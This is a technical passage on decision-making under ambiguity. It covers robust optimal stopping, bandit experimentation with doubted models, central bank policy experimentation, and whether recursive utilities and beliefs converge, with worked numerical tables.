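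**Two urns.** Epstein and Ji apply this to Ellsberg's urns. The known urn wins with probability 1/2. In the unknown urn, the share of red balls is either 1/2 + α or 1/2 − α, and the probability that red is the more common colour lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. The agent can watch a signal whose θ is α or −α before it bets. The solution uses the function

l(r) = 2 ln(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r),

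which is 0 at r = 1/2 and increases with r. Let r̂ solve l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²).

- If (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂, the agent observes nothing and bets on the known urn.
- Otherwise it observes until Z_t reaches z or −z, where z = (σ²/2α) [ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) + ln(r/(1 − r))] and r solves l(r) + l((1 + ε)/2) = 4α³/(cσ²). It then bets on the unknown urn, on the colour that the signal favours.

When the agent stops, r is the lowest probability in its range that it has picked the more common colour. Greater ambiguity lowers r, but it also makes the agent more pessimistic at the start, and the second effect is larger. So z rises with ε until the cutoff, where the agent abruptly switches to not observing at all. The table shows how large the two effects are when α = 1/8 and σ = 1. Epstein and Ji report the first cutoff, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

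| Cost c | Cutoff for ε | Average observation time, no ambiguity | Average time just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| 0.001 | 0.43 | 33 | 42 |

When observation is expensive, ambiguity hardly lengthens it, and a small amount of ambiguity is enough to rule it out.

An agent that has started to observe never then bets on the known urn. It is certain the colours are unequal, so it attributes a signal near zero to noise and is left with the beliefs it started with. If betting on the known urn were right at that point, it would have been right at the outset. Epstein and Ji conjecture that this would change if the agent also thought the colours might be equal.

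They suggest that their result may explain why Trautmann and Zeckhauser's participants neglected a chance to learn at no visible cost. The explanation works only if learning had a hidden cost, such as mental effort, because the cutoff for ε approaches 1 as c approaches zero.

**Two hypotheses.** The second application is Wald's own problem, which has no safe option. Suppose θ is 1 in the Good regime and 0 in the Bad regime, σ = 1 and c = 0.1, and the agent must eventually bet on Good or Bad, winning or losing 1. A trusting agent bets on Good when its belief reaches 0.865 and on Bad when it falls to 0.135. The doubting agent bets on Good when the lowest belief in its range reaches a threshold r, and on Bad when the highest falls to 1 − r. If its priors run from 1 − m to m, r solves l(r) + l(m) = 10.

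| Range of priors for Good | Lowest belief when it bets on Good | What an agent that began at 0.5 would then believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.695 | 0.901 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.805 |

Moderate ambiguity makes the agent demand more evidence than a trusting agent that starts at 0.5. Extreme ambiguity makes it demand less, because further signals look nearly uninformative under its worst-case model. It still always observes something, because both bets look equally bad at the start and it has no safe alternative. In the urn problem, the agent refuses to learn only because it can bet on the known urn instead.

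Epstein and Ji advise the doubting agent to stop if every Bayesian with a prior in its range would stop and make the same choice. They say it may also stop when all of those Bayesians would continue, but their formulas do not support this second claim when payoffs are symmetric. When the doubting agent bets on Good, the belief of the Bayesian with the highest prior has always passed 0.865 already, so that Bayesian would stop too, and only the more sceptical ones would continue.

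### Ambiguity without commitment

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, also use a range of priors but do not enlarge it. Their agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule, uses whichever belief is worst at the time, and cannot commit to a plan. Like Siniscalchi's sophisticated agent, it plans around its own later choices.

In their main model, observation can produce only one kind of news, and that news is conclusive. One of their examples is a researcher trying to prove a theorem. A proof settles the matter, while each day without one makes the theorem a little less likely to be true. In the two-regime version, news arrives at rate 1 per unit of time if the regime is Good and never if it is Bad. The agent bets on Good or Bad, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, and pays 0.2 per unit of time to observe.

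Without news, the log odds of Good fall by 1 per unit of time. A trusting agent whose belief in Good is p expects news at rate p. News is worth 2 to an agent about to bet on Bad, since it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. The agent therefore stops when the expected gain from observing, 2p per unit of time, falls to the cost of 0.2, at a belief of 0.1. From 0.5 this takes 2.20 units of time. An agent that begins with a belief above about 0.84 bets on Good at once.

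**Observing too long.** Now let the priors run from 0.5 to 0.75.

1. At the start, the agent mainly fears that the regime is Bad and that it will pay for a search that cannot succeed. Its worst-case belief is the lowest, 0.5, so it plans to stop after 2.20 units of time.
2. When that time comes without news, its beliefs run from 0.1 to 0.25. The next step would be to bet on Bad, so the agent now fears that the regime is Good after all, and its worst-case belief is the highest, 0.25.
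3. At 0.25, news is worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per unit of time and costs only 0.2. The agent breaks its plan and observes until its highest belief reaches 0.1, after 3.30 units of time.
4. Judged by the belief of 0.5 that guided the original plan, the delay lowers the expected payoff from 0.580 to 0.537.

**Stopping too early.** With a wider range of beliefs, from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent would keep observing for 3.58 units of time if it never intervened. The average payoff of this plan is 0.75 in Good but only 0.28 in Bad. The worst-case belief for the plan is therefore 0.2, where betting on Bad immediately would be better. But if the agent bets on Bad, the worst-case belief becomes 0.8, where observing would be better.

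The agent solves this problem by randomising. At each moment it has a small chance of stopping and betting on Bad, which raises its expected payoff in Bad and lowers it in Good. Auster and colleagues derive the stopping rate that makes these two payoffs equal, so the agent's expected payoff is the same under every belief in the range. In the example the rate starts at 0.27 per unit of time and falls to 0.21. After 1.48 units of time the agent stops randomising, because its highest belief has fallen far enough for it to accept what it will do later. If no news arrives, it has a 30 per cent chance of stopping before then, and otherwise it observes until time 3.58.

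| Agent with priors from 0.2 to 0.8 | When it stops without news | Lowest expected payoff over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Can commit to a plan | 2.10 | 0.580 |
| Foresees its changes of mind | 30% chance before 1.48, otherwise 3.58 | 0.460 |
| Does not foresee them | 3.58 | 0.377 |

The same agent can therefore look impulsive in one run and obstinate in the next. Auster and colleagues prove that widening the set of priors makes the earliest stopping time earlier and the latest one later. The agent randomises only when the range of priors is wide enough. In this example, the highest and lowest priors must differ by more than about 1.23 in log odds, so an agent with priors from 0.5 to 0.75 does not randomise.

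Ambiguity also makes an agent's observation less responsive to the true probability of each regime. When the probability that Good is the true regime is 20 per cent rather than 50 per cent, a trusting agent that knows this cuts its average observation time from 1.54 to 0.76. An agent whose priors run all the way from 0 to 1 stops at a constant rate of 0.316, whatever the true probability. Its average observation time rises from 1.96 to 2.68, because it waits more often for news that cannot come.

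The randomised rule protects the agent only if the opponent cannot react to the outcome of the agent's coin toss. Auster and colleagues show that if the opponent can react, payoffs are symmetric and there is enough ambiguity, the agent still stops early at one particular set of beliefs, although it would observe if its beliefs were slightly higher or lower.

### Why the two models disagree

The two models give different results because the opponent has different powers in each, not because the signals are of different kinds. Auster and colleagues also solve their model with the continuous signal that Epstein and Ji use, and find excessive observation and, with enough ambiguity, randomised early stopping.

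| | Epstein and Ji | Auster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models the agent guards against | The priors, and every way of switching between them over time | The priors only |
| Does the agent abandon plans? | No | Yes, unless it can commit |
| Stopping rule | Two thresholds, or no observation | Two thresholds, and random stopping in between if ambiguity is high |
| Why high ambiguity can cut observation short | Signals look uninformative | The agent expects to observe too long later |

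Epstein and Ji offer their model as advice, and they see no reason to recommend a criterion that produces inconsistent plans to someone who must then work around their own later choices. This is a fair objection to using the randomised rule as a guide, but the enlarged set has the drawback noted earlier, that the agent guards against models it did not originally fear. Auster and colleagues aim to describe behaviour, and they note that an agent who cannot abandon a failing search resembles people who commit the sunk cost fallacy. For someone who designs a rule in advance and can commit to it, the first row of the earlier table applies, and neither the enlarged set nor randomising is needed.

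*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes a third approach. The opponent moves after the data arrive and chooses from the set of beliefs that the agent expects to use at that point. This set need not come from Bayes' rule. A plan evaluated this way agrees with the agent's later choice by construction.

### An entropic penalty in the same problem

Neither paper uses relative entropy, so what follows is an inference from Hansen and Sargent's belief-only recursion. With θ1 = θ2 = θ and no discounting, the agent again chooses as a trusting agent with exponential utility would, here over the payoff net of the cost of signals. Such an agent never abandons a plan, so the stopping rule still has two thresholds, as in Wald's problem, but at different beliefs. The table uses the earlier choice between the risky and the safe action, with a starting belief of 0.5.

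| Cost per signal | Full trust stops at | θ = 1 stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.073 or 0.927 | 0.155 or 0.986 |
| 0.08 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.5, without observing |

The doubting agent gives up on the risky action sooner and needs more evidence to take it. At the lower cost it buys slightly more signals on average (7.1 versus 6.4), but at the higher cost it buys none, much like Epstein and Ji's agent with the known urn.

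If the agent doubts only its belief about the state, the conflict between earlier and later plans returns. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, study such a problem, for example when to close a coal-fired power plant if the owner does not know which climate policy scenario will unfold. They use smooth ambiguity, which with an exponential φ is the same as applying T2 once to the prior. They prove that the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, which reduces the problem to a series of ordinary stopping problems. Their agent commits to its plan at the start, because combining Bayesian learning with consistent plans would strongly restrict the set of models.

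In the example with conclusive news, a penalty of θ2 = 1 moves the planned stopping time towards 2.10, the time at which the plan does equally well in both regimes. An agent with a prior of 0.8 plans to stop at 3.21 instead of 3.58, and one with a prior of 0.2 plans to stop at 1.27 instead of 0.81. But if the first agent reaches 3.21 and applies the penalty again to its updated belief, it will want to observe for another 1.02 units of time. Auster and colleagues describe the same reversal, with a range of priors instead of a penalty.

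### If the regime can switch

All of these results assume a fixed hidden state. With a switching probability of 0.1, the belief in Good can never exceed about 0.924, so an agent using the fixed-state threshold of 0.927 would never stop observing. Confidence also decays while the agent observes, which is another reason to act on a high belief immediately.

At low beliefs the effect is the opposite. In the fixed regime, the trusting agent takes the safe action when its belief in Good falls to 0.073. In the switching regime, if the risky action gives its payoff only once, when the agent takes it, even an agent that is certain of Bad should keep observing. Starting from that certainty, the agent needs about 27 signals on average to see four "ups" in a row, at a cost of 0.54. Its belief in Good is then at least 0.80, so the risky action has an expected payoff of at least 0.60.

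A single irrevocable choice is also less suitable when the hidden state can change. *A sequential test for the drift of a Brownian motion* (Zhitlukhin, 2020) lets a tester revise its decision for a fee, though the hidden drift is fixed. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) has no final choice. The agent acts at every moment while a two-valued state switches at random, and it can buy information at any time for a fixed cost plus a cost that rises with the amount learned. Between purchases, its belief moves back towards the long-run average.

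Barilla proves that the agent eventually either stops buying information or buys it at regular intervals, each time restoring its confidence to one of two target levels. The outcome can depend on the starting belief. An agent that begins poorly informed may never find a purchase worthwhile, while one that begins well informed keeps buying forever. If the state never changed, the agent would buy information at most once.

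Barilla's agent trusts its model. For an agent with a range of priors, the results on forgetting suggest that switching would weaken both over-observation and early stopping. If the priors range from 0.2 to 0.8 and the switching probability is 0.1, the width of the range in log odds is below 1.23 after four periods. Randomised stopping required a width of 1.23 in the example with conclusive news. In a fixed regime, the width would stay the same. Doubt about the signal's accuracy or the switching probability would not fade in this way.

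## Deciding how much to experiment

So far, the agent has received signals regardless of its actions or for a fixed fee. Often, though, it can learn about an action only by taking it. A doctor choosing between a standard treatment with a known success rate and a new one learns about the new one only by prescribing it. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and call the options arms. Pulling an uncertain arm earns a payoff and gives the agent information about that arm, while pulling a safe arm, whose payoff is known, gives no information.

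### What caution costs in information

Suppose the regime in the two-regime example is fixed and the agent chooses at two dates, without discounting. The 0.7 signal now arrives only if the agent takes the risky action. A trusting agent with a belief of 0.45 loses 0.1 on average by taking it at the first date. It then sees the signal and repeats the action only after "up", for an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.15 at the second date. The gain exceeds the loss, so the agent experiments. The table, computed with Hansen and Sargent's belief-only recursion, gives the lowest belief at which the agent takes the risky action at the first date.

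| | Signal arrives whatever the agent does | Signal arrives only after the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| T1 only, θ1 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.436 |
| T2 only, θ2 = 1 | 0.764 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.764 | 0.686 |

The doubting agent still experiments, since its cutoff is lower when only the risky action produces the signal. But at any belief between 0.433 and 0.686, the trusting agent takes the risky action and learns from it, while the doubting agent plays safe and learns nothing. At 0.6, the doubting agent values the signal alone at 0.061, but it forgoes the signal because getting it requires the risky action, which has an entropic value of −0.27.

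Almost all of the change comes from T2, because the risky action's payoff depends on the regime and T2 penalises that exposure. T1 only makes the signal look slightly less useful. The roles of T1 and T2 can change when the agent doubts the payoffs themselves.

### A bandit with one doubted arm

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) solves a case of this kind exactly. The safe arm pays r per unit of time. The ambiguous arm pays at a rate of either L or H, where L < r < H, plus noise of size σ. The agent discounts at rate δ and assigns probability p to the ambiguous arm's rate being H. The agent trusts this belief but distrusts the distribution of the noise, so the model uses T1 but not T2.

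The agent plays against an opponent that can shift the average of the noise by σh per unit of time, at an entropy cost of αh²/(2δ). Here α plays the role of θ. The opponent minimises σh + αh²/(2δ) by choosing h = −σδ/α. The agent then loses a net amount of

σ²δ/(2α)

per unit of time while it uses the ambiguous arm. Pourbabaee calls this the ambiguity cost. It is the same at every belief.

Pourbabaee assumes that the agent knows the opponent's past shifts, and argues that this assumption matters little because the agent can work out the opponent's best choice in equilibrium. The agent subtracts the shift before updating its belief, so doubt lowers the arm's payoff but not how much the agent learns from each unit of time on the arm. An agent that did not know the size of the shift could not tell a poor arm from bad luck, which might slow its learning.

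The value of holding belief p is

v(p) = max{r, m(p) − σ²δ/(2α) + Φ(p)v″(p)/(2δ)},

where m(p) = L + p(H − L) is the arm's expected rate and Φ(p) = (H − L)²p²(1 − p)²/σ² is the speed at which the belief moves. The last term is the value of learning. It is large when the belief moves quickly and when v is strongly curved, so that good news raises the value by more than bad news lowers it.

The agent uses the ambiguous arm when its belief is above a cutoff p̄ and the safe arm when it is below. Pourbabaee finds the cutoff by requiring v to equal r there and to have no kink. With

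η = (r − L)/(H − L) + σ²δ/(2α(H − L)) and λ = ½[1 + √(1 + 8δσ²/(H − L)²)],

the cutoff is

p̄ = (λ − 1)η/(λ − η).

An agent that ignored the value of learning would use η as its cutoff. Pourbabaee describes η as a lower bound on p̄, but the formula implies that it is an upper bound, because learning gives the agent a reason to try the arm at lower beliefs. If η is 1 or more, the agent never tries the arm.

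Pourbabaee's illustration uses r = 0.2, L = 0, H = 1, δ = 0.9, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.14. The ambiguity cost is then 0.514, η is 0.714 and λ is 1.233, which gives a cutoff of 0.321. The table gives the cutoff from the same formula for other values of α.

| α | Ambiguity cost | Cutoff if the agent ignored learning | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (full trust) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.344 | 0.090 |
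| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.194 |
| 0.14 | 0.514 | 0.714 | 0.321 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.685 |
| 0.09 | 0.8 | 1 | Never tries the arm |

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

p̄/(1 − p̄) = [(λ − 1)/λ] × η/(1 − η).

The factor (λ − 1)/λ does not depend on α. In the illustration it is 0.19, so the prospect of learning cuts the odds the agent requires by 81 per cent, however much the agent doubts its model of the noise. Doubt raises the cutoff only by making the ambiguous arm look less profitable. The agent behaves like one that trusts the model but whose ambiguous arm yields 0.514 less, whether the true rate is high or low.

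An outside observer who knows r, L, H and δ can still separate doubt from noise. Pourbabaee points out that the observer can infer σ from how much the agent's belief varies, and then α from the belief at which the agent returns to the safe arm. An observer who does not know the true rates cannot tell doubt from a low opinion of the arm.

### Adding an expert

Suppose an expert now supplies a continuous signal of the arm's true rate, with noise of size γ that the agent does not doubt. The agent receives this signal whichever arm it uses. The new cutoff has the same form, p̃ = (Λ − 1)η/(Λ − η), with

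Λ = 1 + λ1σ²/γ² + (λ2 − 1)(1 + σ²/γ²).

Here λ1 is λ with γ in place of σ, and λ2 is λ with 1/σ² + 1/γ² in place of 1/σ².

With γ = 0.3, Λ is 3.29 and the cutoff rises from 0.321 to 0.635. Pourbabaee proves that the expert never lowers the cutoff. With the expert, the agent can use the safe arm while it waits for good news, instead of having to give up the safe return to learn anything. An agent with a belief of 0.5 would therefore stop using the ambiguous arm once it hired the expert, even though it would know more and be better off.

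The agent would pay at most the difference between its value with an expert and its value without one. In the illustration, this difference peaks at about 0.074 per unit of time, more than a third of the safe return, when the belief is a little below 0.5. Pourbabaee concludes that the best time to hire an expert is when the agent would otherwise try the ambiguous arm but lacks strong evidence in its favour.

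Doubt makes the agent avoid learning from the arm, but it also raises the price the agent would pay to learn from a source it trusts. At a belief of 0.5, Pourbabaee's formulas give a price of 0.074 when α = 0.14 and 0.032 under full trust.

### Sets of priors, and evidence from experiments

Other robust bandit models represent doubt differently. According to Pourbabaee, Caro and Gupta (2013) limit the relative entropy of the doubted probabilities, and Kim and Lim (2015) penalise it. In a 2019 bandit model by Jian Li, the agent has max-min preferences and a rectangular set of priors, whose candidate distributions differ in the shocks they generate.

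In the two-date example, the risky action pays more in Good, and "up" is also more likely in Good. The lowest belief in the agent's set of priors therefore gives both the lowest expected payoff from the risky action and the lowest chance of "up", so the agent acts like a trusting agent with that belief. If its priors run from 0.4 to 0.6, it does not experiment, because 0.4 is below the cutoff of 0.433. A trusting agent with a belief of 0.5 would take the risky action.

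Economists often summarise an arm by its Gittins index, the safe return at which the agent would be indifferent between the two arms. In Pourbabaee's illustration, the index at a belief of 0.5 is 0.841 under full trust and 0.327 when α = 0.14, and the difference is the ambiguity cost.

According to Pourbabaee, Anderson's 2012 experiments tested the same prediction, that people who dislike ambiguity have a lower index for an ambiguous arm and so undervalue what they could learn by exploring it. Meyer and Shi tested it in 1995 with choices between airlines, and Viefers in 2012 with investment choices. People may also have a low index only because they overlook the value of learning, as Trautmann and Zeckhauser's participants often did. The calculation for the expert suggests that the two explanations could be separated by how much an agent would pay for outside information about the arm. An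 agent that doubts the arm should pay more than a trusting agent, while one that overlooks the value of learning should pay less.

### A central bank with two models

An agent in a bandit problem with a safe arm can avoid the uncertain option, but a central bank has no safe arm because it must set some policy every quarter. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, study a bank that does not know which of two models of unemployment is right. They estimated both models on American data from 1948 to early 1963 and found that they fit almost equally well. In their notation, U is the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, v is the inflation the bank plans for the next quarter, and actual inflation π is v plus noise.

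- Samuelson and Solow: U′ = 0.0023 + 0.7971U − 0.2761π + shock
- Lucas: U′ = 0.0007 + 0.8468U − 0.2489(π − v) + shock

In the Samuelson–Solow model, the bank can lower unemployment by planning more inflation. In the Lucas model, only surprise inflation affects unemployment, so planned inflation adds to the bank's loss without any benefit. That loss is ½(U² + 0.1v²) each quarter, where U is the unemployment gap and v is planned inflation, and the discount factor is 0.995. The bank starts with a probability p that the Samuelson–Solow model is right and updates it by Bayes' rule.

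Planned inflation, v, is also an experiment. When v is zero, the two models make similar unemployment forecasts, and the bank learns mainly from random shocks. A high v makes the forecasts differ more, so the bank can distinguish between the models faster.

Cogley and colleagues measure deliberate experimentation by solving two Bellman equations. In the first, the bank foresees how its policy will affect its future beliefs. In the second, it updates p when new data arrive but plans each quarter as if p will never change. The difference between the two policies is due to deliberate experimentation, and the difference between the two values is what that experimentation is worth.

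Deliberate experimentation is worth very little. The two values differ by less than 0.00003 and range from about −0.005 to −0.035. Experimentation also shortens learning only modestly. The next table shows the median number of quarters until p is within 0.01 of the truth, starting with unemployment at its natural rate.

| True model | Starting p | Quarters with deliberate experiments | Quarters without |
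|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.01 | 247 | 267 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.5 | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 0.5 | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 0.99 | 97 | 107 |

The first row takes so long because a bank that is nearly sure of the Lucas model keeps planned inflation close to zero, which produces almost no evidence against its view. A bank that is wrongly sure of the Samuelson–Solow model varies inflation widely to manage unemployment, so it discovers its error sooner. Similarly, an agent in the two-regime example that wrongly leans towards Bad plays safe and gets no evidence.

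When unemployment is high, the bank that deliberately experiments plans more inflation than the bank that does not, and when unemployment is low, it plans less. If the Samuelson–Solow model is right, stimulus helps most when unemployment is high, so an experiment does the least harm then.

Deliberate experiments are worth more when the ordinary policy reveals less. If the weight on inflation in the loss rises from 0.1 to 1, the bank's ordinary policy moves inflation less, so the bank gains more from moving it deliberately to learn. At a weight of 16, planned inflation is so low with or without experimentation that the gain almost disappears.

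The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that you don't experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Robert Lucas thought such experiments "best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest that both men may think the list of models is too short, or that a prior over the models would be hard to specify. They estimate that experimenting brings only a small gain, which supports Blinder's advice for this problem, but they concede that a central bank with broader and vaguer doubts would face a harder learning problem than theirs.

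Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in DSGE Models*, reach a related conclusion for an economy that switches between regimes the central bank cannot observe. The best policy typically includes some experimentation, and a policy that learns without experimenting is a simpler alternative.

### A bank that doubts both the models and its prior

Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008), in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, apply T1 to errors within each of the two models and T2 to errors in the probability p. They report that concern about each kind of error affects the decision rule differently.

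A simplified version of the bank's problem, in which the bank looks only one quarter ahead, shows how the effects can differ. Suppose unemployment is 2.5 percentage points above its natural rate and p is 0.5. The loss is in squared percentage points, and each active penalty is 1. The last column gives the gap between the two models' forecasts of unemployment, which determines how much the bank will learn from the next quarter's data.

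| Doubt | Worst-case p | Planned inflation, per cent a quarter | Gap between forecasts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.22 | 1.06 |
| T1 only | 0.5 | 2.88 | 1.39 |
| T2 only | 0.31 | 1.55 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.76 |

These penalties represent strong doubt, which makes the effects easy to see. With a penalty of 5, the effects go in the same directions but are smaller. Planned inflation is 2.33 with T1 alone, 2.05 with T2 alone and 2.13 with both.

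Under T1, the opponent shifts the shocks to push unemployment further from its natural rate. In the Samuelson–Solow model, the worst-case average gap is 46 per cent larger than the bank would otherwise expect. Each point of inflation then prevents a larger loss, so the bank uses more of it. As a by-product, it learns faster which model is right.

T2 shifts probability towards the Lucas model, which is worse for the bank when unemployment is high because planned inflation cannot lower it. The bank then plans less inflation and learns more slowly. With both adjustments, T2's effect is stronger in this example. T1 makes high unemployment look worse, which widens the gap in value between the two models, so T2 tilts p further.

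Uncertainty can justify either a weaker or a stronger policy response. In 1967, William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly its instrument works should often use it less. Robust control, by contrast, tends to recommend stronger responses. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes these as adjustments of opposite sign to the same response, each depending on what the policymaker holds fixed.

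A bank that looks one quarter ahead has no reason to experiment deliberately, so the table covers only the information that its ordinary policy generates. Deliberate experiments may offset some of the difference. A higher weight on inflation made the ordinary policy less revealing and deliberate experiments more valuable. T2 also makes the ordinary policy less revealing, so it could make deliberate experiments more valuable too.

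### Which way doubt pushes

Robustness can discourage or encourage experimentation, depending on whether the informative action exposes the agent to the error it fears or protects against it. In Pourbabaee's bandit, the agent doubts its model of noise that it can avoid by choosing the safe arm, so T1 discourages experimentation. In the bank's problem, the feared shocks arrive whatever the bank does, and inflation offsets them in one of the two models, so T1 encourages a policy that is also informative. T2 discourages the informative action in both the two-regime example and the bank's problem, because that action helps only in the regime or model that the opponent makes less likely.

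T2 can also push the other way or have almost no effect. Cogley and colleagues find that if the bank puts a weight of 16 on inflation, the bank's value falls as the Samuelson–Solow model becomes more probable, so T2 should tend to raise the weight on that model and therefore planned inflation. When unemployment is at its natural rate, the bank does about equally badly in either model, so T2 leaves p at about 0.5 in the one-quarter calculation.

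Doubt also reduces learning less when the agent can learn without acting. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, point out that bandit models tie exploration to exploitation, although the two can be separated in many applications. For example, a policymaker may assess a new policy while keeping the existing one. In the two-regime example, a doubting agent with a belief of 0.6 would give up 0.03 in payoff for a pilot scheme that produced the signal without the risky payoff. If the signal were "up", the agent would then take the risky action that it had been unwilling to try.

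## Checking whether learning converges

Learning can converge in several senses. The value recursion may have exactly one solution, the agent's beliefs may settle, or its actions may settle on the ones it would choose if it knew the state. A model can have one of these properties without the others, so a modeller has to check each one.

| Question | What to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
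| Does the value recursion have exactly one solution? | Whether payoffs are bounded and, if not, how thin their tails are | There is no solution, or there are several |
| Do beliefs settle on the truth? | Whether the state is fixed, whether the agent knows how the signals work, and whether any of its models is right | Ambiguity lasts forever, or the agent becomes certain of a wrong model |
| Do actions settle on the best ones? | Whether the agent gets the evidence it needs whatever it does, and whether its doubt fades | The agent repeats an inferior action forever |

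### Does the value recursion have one solution?

In the two-regime example, payoffs are bounded and each round of the belief-only recursion shrinks the largest error by the factor β, so the recursion has exactly one solution. This argument fails when payoffs are unbounded, as they are in most macroeconomic models, where the logarithm of consumption can take any value.

Christensen (2021), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, covers the unbounded case for an agent that applies both T1 and T2 to a given stream of payoffs. The result needs two main conditions:

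- The filter has reached its steady state. If it has not, the modeller solves the steady-state problem first and then works backwards through the earlier dates.
- The growth in payoffs from one period to the next, u, has thin tails. This means that for some r above 1, the average of exp(|u|^r/c) is finite for every positive c.

The tail condition holds for any r below 2 when growth is normally distributed, or when it switches between normal distributions with a hidden regime, as in Ju and Miao's model of consumption. The value then exists and is unique among functions with similarly thin tails, for any β below 1 and any positive penalties.

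The tail condition matters because it affects whether errors shrink as the recursion is repeated. A small change in tomorrow's value changes today's value by β times the expected change under the worst-case model. That model puts extra weight on extreme outcomes, so the expectation can be much larger than under the approximating model. If the tails are thin, discounting eventually outweighs this effect. A payoff of −X²/2 with a normal X fails the condition, which fits the earlier finding that such problems break down when θ is too small.

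Christensen gives two examples from asset-pricing research in which the condition fails. In one, the log volatility of consumption growth is normally distributed, which makes very high volatility common enough that the entropic value is minus infinity for every finite θ. In the other, consumption falls in occasional disasters whose frequency varies over time, and the recursion has two solutions.

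The disaster example comes down to one equation. Let b measure how strongly the agent's value falls when disasters become more frequent. Each round of the recursion replaces b with

b₀ + kb/(1 − cb),

where b₀, k and c depend on the preferences and the disaster process. With b₀ = 0.1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.5, both b = 0.23 and b = 0.87 solve the equation. A program that starts at any b below 0.87 converges to 0.23, while one that starts slightly above 0.87 diverges. Christensen's general result singles out the lower solution as the only stable one, so a modeller has a reason to prefer it.

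A numerical solution can hide both problems. Any grid cuts off the extreme states, and on a bounded grid the recursion has exactly one solution, even where the original model has none. A modeller should therefore analyse the tails by hand and check whether the answer keeps changing as the grid widens.

### Long-run averages

Control engineers often drop discounting and rank plans by their average entropic value per period,

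−(θ/n) ln E[exp(−total/θ)],

as the number of periods n grows without limit. Wendell Fleming and Daniel Hernández-Hernández studied this criterion with hidden states in the late 1990s, as did Giovanni Di Masi and Łukasz Stettner. Ideally the limit exists and does not depend on the starting belief. Whether it does depends on how the hidden state moves, as the plan of always taking the risky action shows.

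If the regime switches with probability 0.1 and θ = 1, the average is −0.897 from every starting belief. This is because the sum of the agent's weights on the two regimes grows by a factor of 2.451 per period in the long run, and −ln 2.451 = −0.897.

If the regime is fixed, the criterion depends on the belief only through whether the agent is certain of Good. The average is +1 if the agent is certain and −1 for every other starting belief, even one that gives Good a probability of 0.999. This is because the exponential of the losses in Bad grows so fast that it outweighs the small probability of Bad.

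In a third case, between these two, Bad gives way to Good with probability 0.1 per period and Good then lasts forever. An agent that trusts its model expects a long-run average of +1 wherever it starts. When θ is below about 19, an agent that starts in Bad gets a lower average (0.05 when θ = 10), because the small chance of a very long spell in Bad dominates the exponential. Rolando Cavazos-Cadena and Emmanuel Fernández-Gaucherand showed in 1999, for visible states, that conditions of this kind guarantee a single average only when risk aversion is small enough. A modeller who uses the criterion should therefore check that every regime can recur, and not rely on tests designed for agents that trust their models.

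### Do beliefs settle?

An agent with a single prior becomes certain of a fixed regime under the conditions of Doob's theorem. An agent with a set of priors does too, provided it knows how likely each signal is in each regime. If its priors for Good range from 0.4 to 0.6, seeing 14 "ups" in 20 signals narrows its beliefs to between 0.9983 and 0.9992. Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that ambiguity fades in this way for an agent that draws repeatedly, with replacement, from the same ambiguous urn. The set of priors must exclude 0 and 1, which no evidence can change.

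Ambiguity can last forever if the agent does not know how the signals work. In Epstein and Schneider's 2007 model, signal quality may vary from one signal to the next, with no pattern the agent can learn. Suppose the regime is fixed and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is Good. The agent knows only that each signal is right with a probability between 0.55 and 0.8, and it sees seven "ups" and three "downs". If every "up" had accuracy 0.8 and every "down" had accuracy 0.55, its belief in Good would be 0.9999. With the accuracies reversed, it would be 0.06. If "ups" continue to arrive 70 per cent of the time, this range widens until it covers almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

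Epstein and Schneider's agent avoids this by discarding explanations that make the data too improbable. After the ten signals, the best explanation in which the regime is Good makes the data ten times as probable as the best one in which it is Bad. After 100 signals in the same proportions, the ratio is about ten billion, so the agent becomes sure that the regime is Good. It still does not know whether the next signal will be right with probability 0.55 or 0.8, so its lowest value for a ticket that pays +1 on "up" and −1 on "down" remains 0.1 and its highest 0.6, however much data it sees.

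Beliefs can also settle on something false. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if none of an agent's models is right, its belief concentrates on the model closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4. The relative entropy of the truth with respect to the model is 0.31 for 0.9 and 0.08 for 0.4, so the agent becomes certain of 0.4. It then bets on tails forever, winning or losing 1 each time, and loses 0.2 per toss on average, when it could have earned 0 by not betting.

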